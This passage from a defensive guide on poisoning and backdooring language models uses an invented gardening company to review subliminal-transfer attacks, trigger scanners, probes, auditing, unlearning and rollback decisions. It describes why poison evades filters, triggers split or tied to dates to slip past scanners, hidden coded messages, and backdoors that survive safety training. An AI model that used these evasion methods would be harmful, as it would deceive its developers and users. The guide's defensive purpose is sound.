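Each figure is an average over the four subjects. Removing examples at random, the control, can't have strengthened the attack, yet average success rose by five points, so differences of that size are probably chance. By this standard, paraphrasing is the only treatment that clearly helped across all four students. Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal, which slightly understates it. Paraphrasing cut the success rate of the pro-Reagan attack on GPT-4.1 Mini from 76 to 24 per cent, though the pro-UK attack on the same model rose from 46 to 52 per cent. No defence reliably stopped all four attacks. The informed classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely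 but left the other three with success rates between 34 and 56 per cent.

The poisoned datasets contained little that the screens could detect. Neither the judges nor the word-frequency checks flagged more than 5.8 per cent of any poisoned dataset. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2 per cent, less than the 7.8 per cent it flagged in clean data. The word-frequency checks picked up irrelevant features such as the formatting of computer code.

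Part of the explanation is that the attackers had already run a similar judge with a similar briefing and thrown away whatever it caught. Another part is that each example carries only a faint trace of the teacher's preference, too faint for a filter to act on. When asked to sort examples into clean data and the four kinds of poison, the informed classifier was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A student model trained on tens of thousands of examples absorbs the combined effect of these traces.

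Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger. They instructed Gemma to love Reagan when rewriting the prompts and to love Catholicism when answering them, then mixed 25,000 of the resulting examples with 25,000 clean ones. The trained models favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan, and the effect survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. Using Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target worked much worse.

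### What the same screens did catch

The same methods did very well against cruder attacks. The uninformed judge caught every "BadMagick" example, as the word-frequency check had, but it also flagged 6 per cent of the other examples. Both informed methods removed all the poison from a dataset that leads a model to adopt the persona of Hitler. The informed judge also found all the poison in a subtler dataset about Israeli dishes, where the word-frequency check found none.

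The researchers also reconstructed an attack that hides messages in innocent-looking answers to multiple-choice questions. An informed judge, given the codebook, removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

These results are a good reason to keep screening. Screening forces an attacker to give up obvious triggers and harmful text. The alternative in *Phantom Transfer* takes much more work, because the attacker has to generate most or all of the dataset instead of slipping 90 bad answers into someone else's.

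### How far the result reaches

The datasets in the main experiments were entirely poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A set of 5,000 examples with 2,000 poisoned was as effective as a set of 10,000 with 4,000 poisoned. By contrast, clean data did little to weaken the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. A general preference probably differs from a backdoor because every ordinary answer trains the model back towards normal behaviour.

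The lowest share of poison in the mixing experiment was 10 per cent. Each of Fernhill's 100 writers supplies 1 per cent, so a single dishonest writer probably could not use this attack. The attack is more realistic when one party controls the whole set, for instance if a supplier generates all the answers with a model, or if the writers all secretly use the same compromised assistant.

The type of prompt also matters. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, Gemma named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for the same number of answers to narrower prompts. Open-ended prompts give the teacher more freedom in its choice of words. Practical gardening questions fall somewhere between the two types.

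The planted behaviours were mild, such as naming a favourite country in five words. Nobody has shown that this method can plant something as specific as a recommendation for a dangerous pesticide dose. The method also affected claims that a model makes about itself. After training on 5,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B claimed to be conscious in 56 per cent of tests, compared with 16 per cent after clean training. In another experiment, with 30 public figures as targets, the attack's strength varied from one figure to the next in ways an attacker could not predict.

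The attack also seems to have lowered the model's general performance. GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 23 and 36 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on Gemma's poisoned data, compared with 56 per cent after training on Gemma's clean data. A developer might notice a drop of that size, though the drop was much smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher.

The training method may also matter. Draganov and colleagues trained their open models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute, adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, transferred the planted preference less than LoRA did at every learning rate tried. If Fernhill has the resources for full fine-tuning, it may gain some protection against this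 attack, but there is no reason to expect similar protection against backdoors in general.

### Judging the whole dataset instead of each example

A trace too faint to filter out single examples can still reveal that a dataset is poisoned. Suppose the poison shifts some measurable feature of each answer by 0.02 standard deviations. That shift is too small to see in one answer, but the random error in an average of *n* answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Over 52,000 answers, the error is about 0.004 standard deviations, and the shift is more than four times as large.

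*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports success with this approach. The researchers compared poisoned datasets with a clean baseline using word2vec and Sentence-BERT, two simple and fairly old ways of turning text into numbers. They could match datasets to biases on a short list of candidates, and could discover the subject of a bias without a list. They also propose a way to estimate the signal when the defender doesn't know which model the attacker used, which is the situation a real developer would face.

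This qualifies the claim in *Phantom Transfer* that even a defender who knows exactly how the poison got there can't filter it out. The claim holds when the defender tries to remove the bad examples and keep the rest. Fernhill often doesn't need to do that, because it can reject a delivery and ask for another. It could have a trusted model or a few trusted writers answer several thousand of the same prompts, compare the two sets of answers in aggregate, and investigate if the supplier's set leans towards one brand of fungicide.

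Other proposals try to weaken the transfer during training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds to the training examples the instruction that produces the unwanted trait. This is meant to make the model associate the trait with the instruction and show less of it in ordinary use. The developer has to know the trait, so this would work best after a dataset-level test had identified the subject.

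*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts and mixing data from several teachers reduced subliminal learning. Mixing helps only if the other teachers are sound. When Draganov and colleagues combined data from two teachers with the same planted preference, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the subject of that preference in 22 to 44 per cent of answers. Data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, looks less promising. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) answers "Not Reliably" in its full title.

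### Guarantees from voting

All these methods can fail against an attack their designers did not foresee. Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee that holds for any poison, up to a certain amount. The best-known one, partition aggregation, dates from 2021 and does not try to find the poison.

The developer divides the training data into *k* parts, assigning each example by its hash, and trains a separate model on each part. All *k* models classify each new input, and the most common prediction becomes the final answer. An example that an attacker adds affects only the part it is assigned to, so it can change only one model's prediction. The developer uses a hash because it depends only on the example itself. If examples were assigned to parts in order, one extra example near the beginning would move all the later ones into different parts.

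Suppose 50 models vote on whether a photograph shows a diseased leaf, and "diseased" wins by 35 votes to 15. In the worst case, every part that the attacker changes moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After nine changes the result is 26 to 24 and the answer stands. After ten it is 25 to 25, and the answer depends on how the developer breaks ties. The vote therefore survives nine changed parts whatever the tie rule. In general, a vote of *a* to *b* survives *t* changed parts if

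*t* < (*a* − *b*)/2.

Altering an example can change its hash and move it to another part, so one alteration may change two parts. The guarantee also means only that poison did not change the answer, which may have been wrong already.

Splitting the data among separate models is impractical for pretraining a language model. If 250 poisoned documents all landed in different parts, Fernhill would need at least 501 models, all in agreement, to guarantee an answer. Each would train on about 519 million tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while Fernhill's full corpus would support one with 13 billion. The small models would be much too weak to make a useful assistant.

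Voting is also harder with generated text, because a language model writes an answer one token at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list as a classifier does. Two sound models may give the same advice in different words, which splits the vote. If an attacker can change one token, that change can affect every later token, so a guarantee for the whole answer requires a wide enough voting margin at every token.

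*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) is an attempt to overcome this. The researchers divided a set of preference data into 20 parts, trained a model on each and had the models vote on every token. They poisoned 10 per cent of the data to make OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, bring up a chosen subject. With a single model, the attack succeeded 24.3 per cent of the time for Starbucks and 35.7 per cent for Donald Trump. With 20 models voting, the rates fell to 1.6 and 1.5 per cent.

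That is much better protection than the formal guarantee provides. Poison spread at random through a tenth of the data would touch all 20 parts, and no certificate covers that case. The researchers describe their certificates as conservative and expect voting to do better against real attackers than against the worst case. The experiment used a small model and one stage of post-training, so it does not show that the method would work for pretraining or for a large commercial model.

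NSA and its partners also recommend combining several models, because poison may affect only some of them. That holds only if the models learned from different data, since 20 models trained on the same poisoned file could all learn the same backdoor. Related work applies voting to data from several sources. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes learning from several teacher models to protect against subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a consensus method that suppresses a trait when only a minority of the datasets for a task carry it. The models still learn the trait, but their consensus keeps it out of the answers.

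Fernhill could use voting for its purchased examples. If it divided them by writer instead of by hash, with two writers in each of 50 parts, a vote of 35 to 15 would withstand nine dishonest writers even if they had poisoned everything they wrote. It would have to run 50 models to answer each question, which is probably too expensive for general gardening advice but might be worth it for questions about whether a plant is poisonous. All 50 would start from the same pretrained model, so the vote would not protect against a backdoor from the web text.

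## Testing the trained model and recovering from poisoning

If poisoned text gets past Fernhill's screens, the company can look for it next in the trained model. PW.7.2, a High-priority task in SP 800-218A, includes a recommendation to scan every model for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. Under PW.8.2, developers should retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a data source, and under RV.1.2 they should keep scanning it, mostly by automated means. NSA and its partners also want fresh validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model.

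Scanning a model's files for malware is routine. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes ordinary malware scanners as the first defence against a malicious program hidden in those files, which runs as soon as someone loads the model. A backdoor is harder to find because it consists only of parameter values. Booth and colleagues name no method for finding one, and each proposed method covers only some kinds. Fernhill can therefore run a scan and record the result, as PW.7.2 asks, but a clean result rules out very little beyond the kinds of backdoor that the scan can detect.

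### Searching for the trigger

Nobody can try every possible trigger, so a practical scanner has to narrow the search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes how Microsoft's scanner does this, relying on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The scanner works in four steps.

1. **Leakage.** It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 combinations of the settings that control how the model picks each word. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
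2. **Repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs, keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings.
3. **Scoring.** It cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Testing.** It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

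The score for a candidate *x* in the third step is

score(*x*) = average over questions of [*γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × match],

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the words of the question draw on the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which a backdoored model processes almost separately from the question. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next word, and it falls when a trigger forces a set response. Match measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in place.

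Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

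Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 per cent, the scanner would have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 13. Microsoft plans for the scanner to check large public collections of models, where even a 1 per cent rate would produce many false alarms.

The scanner did better than two earlier tools. On 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, it found every backdoor. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, found 92 per cent, and ICLScan, which needs the planted behaviour to be specified in advance, found 33 per cent. On 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner found 83 per cent, BAIT 77 per cent and ICLScan 42 per cent. BAIT's percentages match 12 and 10 out of 13, not out of 12, so the tools may not have been tested on exactly the same models.

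A scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, which would remove this advantage.

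### Backdoors the scanner may miss

The scanner finds candidate triggers without knowing what the attacker planted, but its final test depends on the kind of output the trigger produces. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. If a trigger made Fernhill's assistant recommend a particular fungicide in varied wording, both measures would probably miss it, so Fernhill would have to write a third. Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it needs the model's files. Fernhill has the files for its own model but would not have them for a model it used through another company's online service.

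All the backdoors in the experiment came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. A backdoor planted through 250 poisoned web pages among 260 million might be much harder to extract, because the model has so much else to reproduce. The scanner has not been shown to work in that case.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an outside test of the idea that models leak their triggers. The backdoor responded to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and the only output related to the backdoor was a question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have activated the planted behaviour. They used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so this is not a full test of the scanner, but it is evidence that a trigger defined by meaning leaks less readily than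 a repeated string.

Even knowing the planted behaviour may not help much in finding such triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to the circumstances that set it off, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker can also split the trigger into two parts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes backdoors that need one phrase in the developer's standing instructions and another in the user's message. A scanner that tried one phrase at a time could test both without activating the backdoor.

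### Reading a model's internal activity

A trigger may change a model's internal activity even when a scanner can't reconstruct it. Researchers look for this change with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers passing through a model's layers. One way to build a probe is to record the activity for two contrasting sets of text, subtract one average from the other, and use the resulting direction *v* to score new activity *a*:

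score = *v* · *a*.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes of this kind detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. The probes worked even when the contrasting texts lacked the trigger.

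These probes read activity while the trigger is present, so they can't find a backdoor before release unless a tester happens to trigger it. Fernhill could run one on live conversations instead. If customers asked a million questions a month, 50 of them contained the trigger, and the probe wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, Fernhill would get about 10,000 false alarms and at most 50 real ones. The probe would be more useful for deciding when an agent should pause and ask for approval, since a false alarm would then take a few seconds to handle instead of requiring an investigation.

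Results from one model may not carry over to others. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features, separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The trigger switched the language from English to French or German. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model in which probes could not detect part of the trigger's signal, even though that part still affected the output. The model's developers planted that trigger during pretraining, so it resembles the web-text threat to Fernhill more closely than most test cases do.

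Searching a model for unfamiliar internal components could also fail to reveal poisoning. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that language-switching triggers mostly used the same components as ordinary French and German. A planted preference for a fungicide might similarly use the components that the model normally uses to compare products.

### Questioning by an auditing model

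Another option is to question the model and have a second model judge the answers. Draganov and colleagues tried three versions of this on models trained with the poisoned data from *Phantom Transfer*. They asked direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?". They also started an answer, for instance "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. Finally, they used Petri, a program in which one model questions the trained model at length and another reviews the transcript.

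In direct questioning, the judge found something wrong in every round with models that had an ordinary planted preference, but also in 30 per cent of rounds with a clean model. If one model in 100 were poisoned, only about 3 per cent of alarms from a test with those rates would be correct. Prefilled answers gave mixed results, and Petri's scores barely differed between the poisoned models and the clean one.

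Direct questions and prefilled answers both did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. This is expected, since an auditor who never mentions Ronald Reagan mostly sees the model's normal behavior. Fernhill can improve its chances by asking about subjects that someone would pay to influence, such as each major brand of fungicide, and by asking the same questions before and after fine-tuning. The earlier version acts as a control, so Fernhill doesn't mistake oddities that predate fine-tuning for signs of poisoning.

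The prefilled-answer technique appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), an exercise in which Anthropic gave a model a concealed aim and had investigators look for it. Such an exercise is good for learning which tools investigators find useful, but it can't provide a false alarm rate. Measuring that rate would require the same investigators to examine many clean models without knowing which ones were clean.

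Draganov and colleagues suggest giving auditing programs access to a model's internal activity and comparing that activity before and after fine-tuning. Fernhill could do both with its own model, but a company that buys answers through an online service usually can't.

### Whether a sudden change means an attack

Some poisoning will be discovered only after release, so operators need to recognise it. NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb for distinguishing an attack from data drift, in which a system's inputs gradually become different from its training data. A slow change in performance is more likely to be caused by drift, and an abrupt, dramatic one by an attack.

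The rule suits systems that keep learning from new input and attackers who want quick results. It would have been right for Tay. It works poorly for backdoors, which can leave ordinary performance unchanged.

Suppose Fernhill gives a million answers a month, and 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, are normally poor. Chance alone would move that number up or down by about 140 from month to month. Fifty triggered answers would be too few to stand out from this variation, so Fernhill would see neither drift nor an attack.

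Abrupt changes also have innocent causes. One of the sheet's examples of drift is a supplier that switches from miles to kilometres, which would immediately spoil a system's results. And an attacker who corrupts customer ratings a little each week could produce the slow decline that the rule attributes to drift.

A trigger tied to the date would make it harder to tell when the data was poisoned. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) discusses backdoors that respond to the current year in a model's instructions and pass standard safety tests before the trigger year. If such a backdoor activated on 1 January, the rule would correctly suggest an attack, but investigators who searched only the data added in December might miss the poison, which could be years old.

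Whenever performance changes, Fernhill can narrow down the cause by rerunning a fixed set of 1,000 questions with the same settings. If the model's file still matches its signed hash and its answers are the same, the cause is probably in what customers are now asking or in something around the model, such as a search tool. If the answers differ, somebody has changed the model or its settings. This test can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the 1,000 questions, but unlike a graph of performance, it can separate these two kinds of cause.

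### Containing the damage

Eight months after release, customers report that Fernhill's assistant calls one company's fungicide harmful to pets, which is false. Under RV.2.2, Fernhill should already have criteria for withdrawing the model or returning to an earlier one. Booth and colleagues also suggest that developers consider being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue by other means. For a gardening company, the fallback could be as simple as a set of approved answers about pesticides and a telephone number for other questions.

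How much of the assistant Fernhill should switch off depends on the possible harm. A false warning about one product justifies replacing the assistant's answers on fungicides while the rest stays in service. If the assistant had recommended a dangerous dose, or if it were an agent that could run commands, Fernhill should withdraw it completely until Fernhill knew more.

Blocking the trigger is a weak form of containment because Fernhill may not know the trigger, and even if it does, other wordings may also work. Restricting what the model can do is usually safer than filtering what users type.

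Fernhill should also stop training on new feedback and save the current model, its instructions, the customers' conversations and the relevant logs. Immediately fine-tuning the model to remove the fault could destroy the best evidence of how the fault got there.

### Tracing the behaviour to its data

The investigators first need questions that reliably produce the false warning. They can then ask every saved version of the model those questions. If the pretrained model answers accurately and the fine-tuned one doesn't, the purchased examples are probably the cause.

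This comparison can mislead because clean fine-tuning can strengthen a backdoor planted in pretraining, as Hu and colleagues found with their poisoned agents. Fernhill should therefore look for any trace of the behaviour in the pretrained model, not just for the point where it becomes common.

The next step is an ordinary text search for the fungicide's name. This takes little compute even across 520 GB, and it may turn up a cluster of suspicious answers at once. It won't find poison that never mentions the subject, such as the data in *Phantom Transfer*.

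Influence estimates are a way to look for examples without knowing their wording. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient. An example that pushed them in the same direction as the bad answer would have may have helped cause it. One common estimate adds up this agreement over several checkpoints:

influence of *z* on *b* ≈ sum over checkpoints of [learning rate × (gradient of *z* · gradient of *b*)],

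where *z* is a training example and *b* is the bad answer. With only two parameters, a bad answer with gradient (2, 1) and an example with gradient (1, 1) would give 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, a push in the same direction. An example with gradient (−1, 1) would give −1, a slight push the other way.

Fernhill can calculate this only for data and checkpoints it has kept, which is a practical reason to treat PS.1.2's optional item on storage as a requirement. Computing is also a limit, because finding an example's gradient takes about as much of it as training on that example once. Scoring the full web corpus at a single checkpoint would therefore take roughly as much computing as the original pretraining. Scoring the 52,000 purchased examples would take about 0.01 per cent of that if they average 500 tokens each. It makes sense to narrow the web text with provenance and text search before scoring it.

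A high score is a reason to look at an example, but it doesn't prove that the example did harm. Fernhill can test its conclusion by repeating the fine-tuning without the suspect examples. Suppose the scores point to writer 37, and a reader finds 70 slanted answers among that writer's 520. If a model fine-tuned without those 520 no longer gives the false warning, while one fine-tuned without 520 randomly chosen examples still does, Fernhill has good evidence that writer 37's examples caused it. With three passes over the data, each run would use about 0.03 per cent of the compute needed for pretraining.

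### Whether further training removes the poison

Once Fernhill knows the cause, it could train the model to answer correctly. This works best when the developer knows exactly what the attacker planted, as in the small test by Souly and colleagues with German questions and English answers. General safety training is much less dependable. *Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, showed that several standard safety training methods could leave a backdoor in place. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, it also found that training against hostile prompts made backdoors harder to detect.

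Later work has qualified that result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. In this method, the trainer disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The trainer still has to know what bad behaviour to provoke, which Fernhill would know after the customers' complaints but not before release.

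Engineers can also try to switch off the features responsible for the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* reports that removing some features suppressed the switch to another language, but that features which recognised a trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. An engineer could therefore remove a feature that detects the trigger very accurately and leave the backdoor working. If a backdoor shares components with normal skills, removing those components may also damage the skills.

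### Whether unlearning removes the poison

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen examples from a trained model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without those examples. Most methods approximate this by adjusting the model's parameters, which takes a small fraction of the computation needed for retraining.

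Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) concluded that machine unlearning fails to remove data poisoning attacks. One difficulty is that investigators may have found only some of the poisoned data after an attack. Unlearning grew out of privacy law, where the developer has a complete list of the data to forget.

In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) address this case. They modified an existing method, which weakens the parameters that matter most to the identified examples, so that unusual examples would distort it less. They report that the modified method removed poison better and did less damage to the rest of the model, with the average loss of accuracy falling from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. Their work is a reason to keep testing unlearning, but not to assume that it will work on a large language model. Xue's attempt to make a model forget chosen records, which only partly succeeded, is another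 reason for caution.

Attackers can exploit unlearning too. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes an attack that adds two sets of data, one harmful and one that masks the harm. When the developer unlearns the masking data, the harmful data begins to affect the model's behavior. In another attack, the added data forces far more unlearning than usual and wastes the developer's computing time. If Fernhill promised to delete any customer's contributions on request, it would need to test the model after each round of deletions, as it does after adding data.

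Retraining from scratch is more reliable, but it also depends on finding the poison. Schoepf and Foster point out that any poison left in the data will put the trigger back into the new model.

### A rollback decision for Fernhill

NIST SP 800-218A advises developers to consider the time and expense of rebuilding a model, but it doesn't estimate either. Fernhill can make a rough comparison by counting tokens. The table assumes that Fernhill's pretraining took 30 days and that all of its post-training required 1 per cent more computing, or about seven hours.

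| Option | What Fernhill must have kept | Computing, relative to pretraining | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the previous release | That model, its instructions and its test results | Almost none | It may contain the same poison, and it lacks later improvements |
| Repeat post-training without writer 37 | The pretrained model, all post-training data, writers' names and settings | 1% | Other dishonest writers, and anything planted in the web text |
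| Unlearn writer 37's examples | The current model, the 520 examples and a sample of sound ones | Under 1% | The behaviour may remain or return |
| Continue pretraining on 3.6 billion trusted tokens, then repeat post-training | The pretrained model, trusted text and all post-training data | 2.4% | A backdoor may weaken without disappearing |
| Retrain from the beginning | The full corpus, its provenance records and every processing program | 101%, plus new screening | Any poison that investigators missed |

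Keeping old models is cheap. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 GB, a twentieth of the space its training tokens need. A checkpoint from which Fernhill could resume training would be several times larger, because it must also hold the training program's running averages, but storing a few checkpoints still costs very little compared with a month of training.

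For the fungicide, Fernhill should return to the previous release on the first day, provided that release came before writer 37's work and answers the test questions correctly. It should then repeat post-training from the pretrained model without any of the writer's 520 examples, because someone who slanted 70 answers may have slanted others less obviously. Repeating post-training costs less than half as much as further pretraining and avoids the uncertainty of unlearning.

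The choice is harder if the false claim came from comments in the web text. The previous release probably shares the same pretrained model, so returning to it may not help. Restarting from an intermediate checkpoint would not save much training either. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training run, the first will appear on average after 1/251 of it, or 0.4 per cent, so Fernhill would have to repeat almost the whole run to be sure of avoiding them all.

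Fernhill could instead gamble that an early checkpoint had seen too few poisoned documents to reach the threshold. A checkpoint from 30 per cent of the way through training would have seen about 75 of the 250, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Removing the remaining poison and resuming from there would save nine days. But the threshold for a different behaviour may be lower, and a false claim has no sharp threshold. An early checkpoint is much more useful when all the poison entered training at about the same time, for example in a collection of gardening articles that Fernhill added only in the last tenth of training.

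A simple comparison can help decide whether to retrain. Let *C* be the extra cost of retraining, *D* the damage if the poison remains, *p* the chance that it remains after the cheaper repair and *q* the chance that it remains after retraining. Retraining is worth the money if

(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *C*.

If Fernhill thinks the chances are 30 and 10 per cent, the damage would have to be more than five times the extra cost to justify it. Fernhill would find the extra cost hard to justify for a false claim about one fungicide, which it can correct with approved answers until its next scheduled pretraining run. It could easily justify the cost for an agent that might run an attacker's program on customers' computers. The probabilities are guesses, so Fernhill should check whether varying them changes the decision.

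### Retesting the repaired model

Fernhill then has to test the new model as PW.8.2 recommends, including with the questions that exposed the fault. It should vary their wording, add any suspected trigger in several forms and repeat each one, since a weakened backdoor may work only occasionally. If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent tests, its true rate is probably below

3 / *n*,

with about 95 per cent confidence. Three hundred clean answers therefore leave room for a rate of almost 1 per cent. Three thousand would reduce this to 0.1 per cent, for questions like the ones tested.

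A backdoor may also stop producing its usual result while the model still recognises the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measures recognition and behaviour separately by training agents to announce that they have recognised a trigger before carrying out the planted action. If a treated agent still makes the announcement but no longer completes the action, the treatment has blocked the behaviour without erasing the link to the trigger.

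Real attackers won't include such an announcement, but Fernhill can use the method to test its repairs. It could plant a harmless backdoor of this kind in a separate copy of the model, apply the same repair and check whether the backdoor still works. If the copy still responds to its trigger, Fernhill has reason to doubt the repair on the real model. A pass is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the attacker's backdoor may be more persistent than Fernhill's. Fernhill must keep the copy out of any release.

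Under RV.3.3, Fernhill looks for similar problems elsewhere, which would mean checking the other 99 writers' answers about branded products. Under RV.3.4, it changes the process that let the problem in. Having a second person review every answer that names a product would be sensible and would cost far less than retraining again.

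## Checking a supplier's claims about its training data

Brindle, an invented chain of garden centres, wants to put Fernhill's assistant on its website and has hired a web company to build the chat page. Brindle is an acquirer in the profile's terms. It can't inspect 260 million documents, and probably nobody on its staff could judge them, so it has to decide how far to trust Fernhill's claims about the data.

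### Dividing the tasks by contract

Booth and colleagues expect several organisations to share responsibility for the profile's tasks, since one may produce a model, another host it and others use it. They suggest that the acquirer make an agreement stating which party is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has done its part. They let the parties decide how to divide the tasks.

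Dividing the work by task alone can leave some data unchecked. Suppose the web company fine-tunes Fernhill's model on 3,000 questions from Brindle's customers. If the contract assigns PW.3.1, the search for poisoned data, to "the model producer", Fernhill will screen its own data and nobody will screen the 3,000 questions. In some of the experiments described earlier, fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor. Brindle should therefore assign the task separately for each dataset, making Fernhill responsible for the web text and the purchased examples, and the web company responsible for the customers' questions.

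The web company has never seen Fernhill's data, so any statement it signed would only repeat Fernhill's. Brindle needs Fernhill's own evidence, or the right to send an assessor to look at it. Brindle can probably negotiate that with a company of Fernhill's size, but it would usually have to accept standard terms and published documents from one of the largest developers.

### How little "known" promises

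NSA and its partners advise anyone using third-party data or models to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that these are free from "known compromised data". They also advise caution about using a model without such assurances.

Fernhill could truthfully sign that certificate without having checked anything. Let *p* be the chance that a dataset of this kind is poisoned, and *r* the chance that the supplier's checks would find the poison. If suppliers sign only when they have found nothing, the chance that a certified dataset is poisoned is

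*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

Suppose *p* is 10 per cent. If the supplier made no checks, the chance of poisoning remains 10 per cent after it signs the certificate. Checks that would find poison half the time reduce the chance to 5.3 per cent, and checks that would find it nine times in ten reduce it to 1.1 per cent. The certificate's wording is the same in all three cases. The certificate also gives suppliers a reason not to check, because a supplier that finds poison can no longer sign it.

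The agencies want more from dataset curators, who should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. This certification isn't limited to "known" problems. Any large collection of web text contains mistakes, so an honest curator of one would have to refuse to certify it or rely heavily on the phrase "to the best of their ability".

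The narrower certificate is still useful because, if Fernhill had discovered writer 37's slanted answers and signed anyway, Brindle could rely on the false statement in a dispute. And no supplier could honestly promise that its data contains no undiscovered poison. The certificate would be more useful if Fernhill added which datasets it examined, when and how, and what share of planted test documents its screen caught. Brindle should also require Fernhill to report any compromise it learns of later, since poison discovered in June was not "known" when Fernhill signed in March.

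### Disclosed, attested and verified

A supplier discloses information about its training data by giving it to buyers or the public. It attests to that information when a named person signs a statement and the supplier accepts consequences if the statement is false. A claim is independently verified only when someone outside the supplier's control has examined the evidence.

A fully published corpus can be more useful to a buyer than a signed claim about a secret one, because anyone can test the published data, even if the developer has attested to nothing. With only the signed claim, the buyer has someone to hold responsible but can't examine the data.

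The profile blurs this distinction slightly by counting attestations among a developer's artefacts, or pieces of evidence. An attestation is evidence that somebody made a claim. An assessor who wants evidence that the claim is true has to ask for the records behind it, as in this table.

| Task | Artefact to ask for | Test to run on it | A hollow answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PW.3.1, search for poisoning and tampering | A dated report for each dataset, with methods, share flagged and results on planted test documents | Supply 50 harmless test documents that the supplier has not seen, and count how many its screen catches | "We filter our data for quality and safety" |
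| PW.3.2, track provenance | Records by source, including a list of data of unknown origin | Trace 60 randomly chosen records back to their sources | "All our data comes from reputable sources", with nothing marked unknown |
| PS.1.2, protect data from change | A manifest signed when the data arrived, and the log of changes and failed checks | Watch the supplier recompute hashes for a random sample of files | "Our data is encrypted in a secure cloud" |
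| PW.4.4, verify acquired components | A list of outside datasets and models, with versions, hashes and the checks made before use | Download one again from its publisher and compare the hashes | "We work only with trusted partners" |
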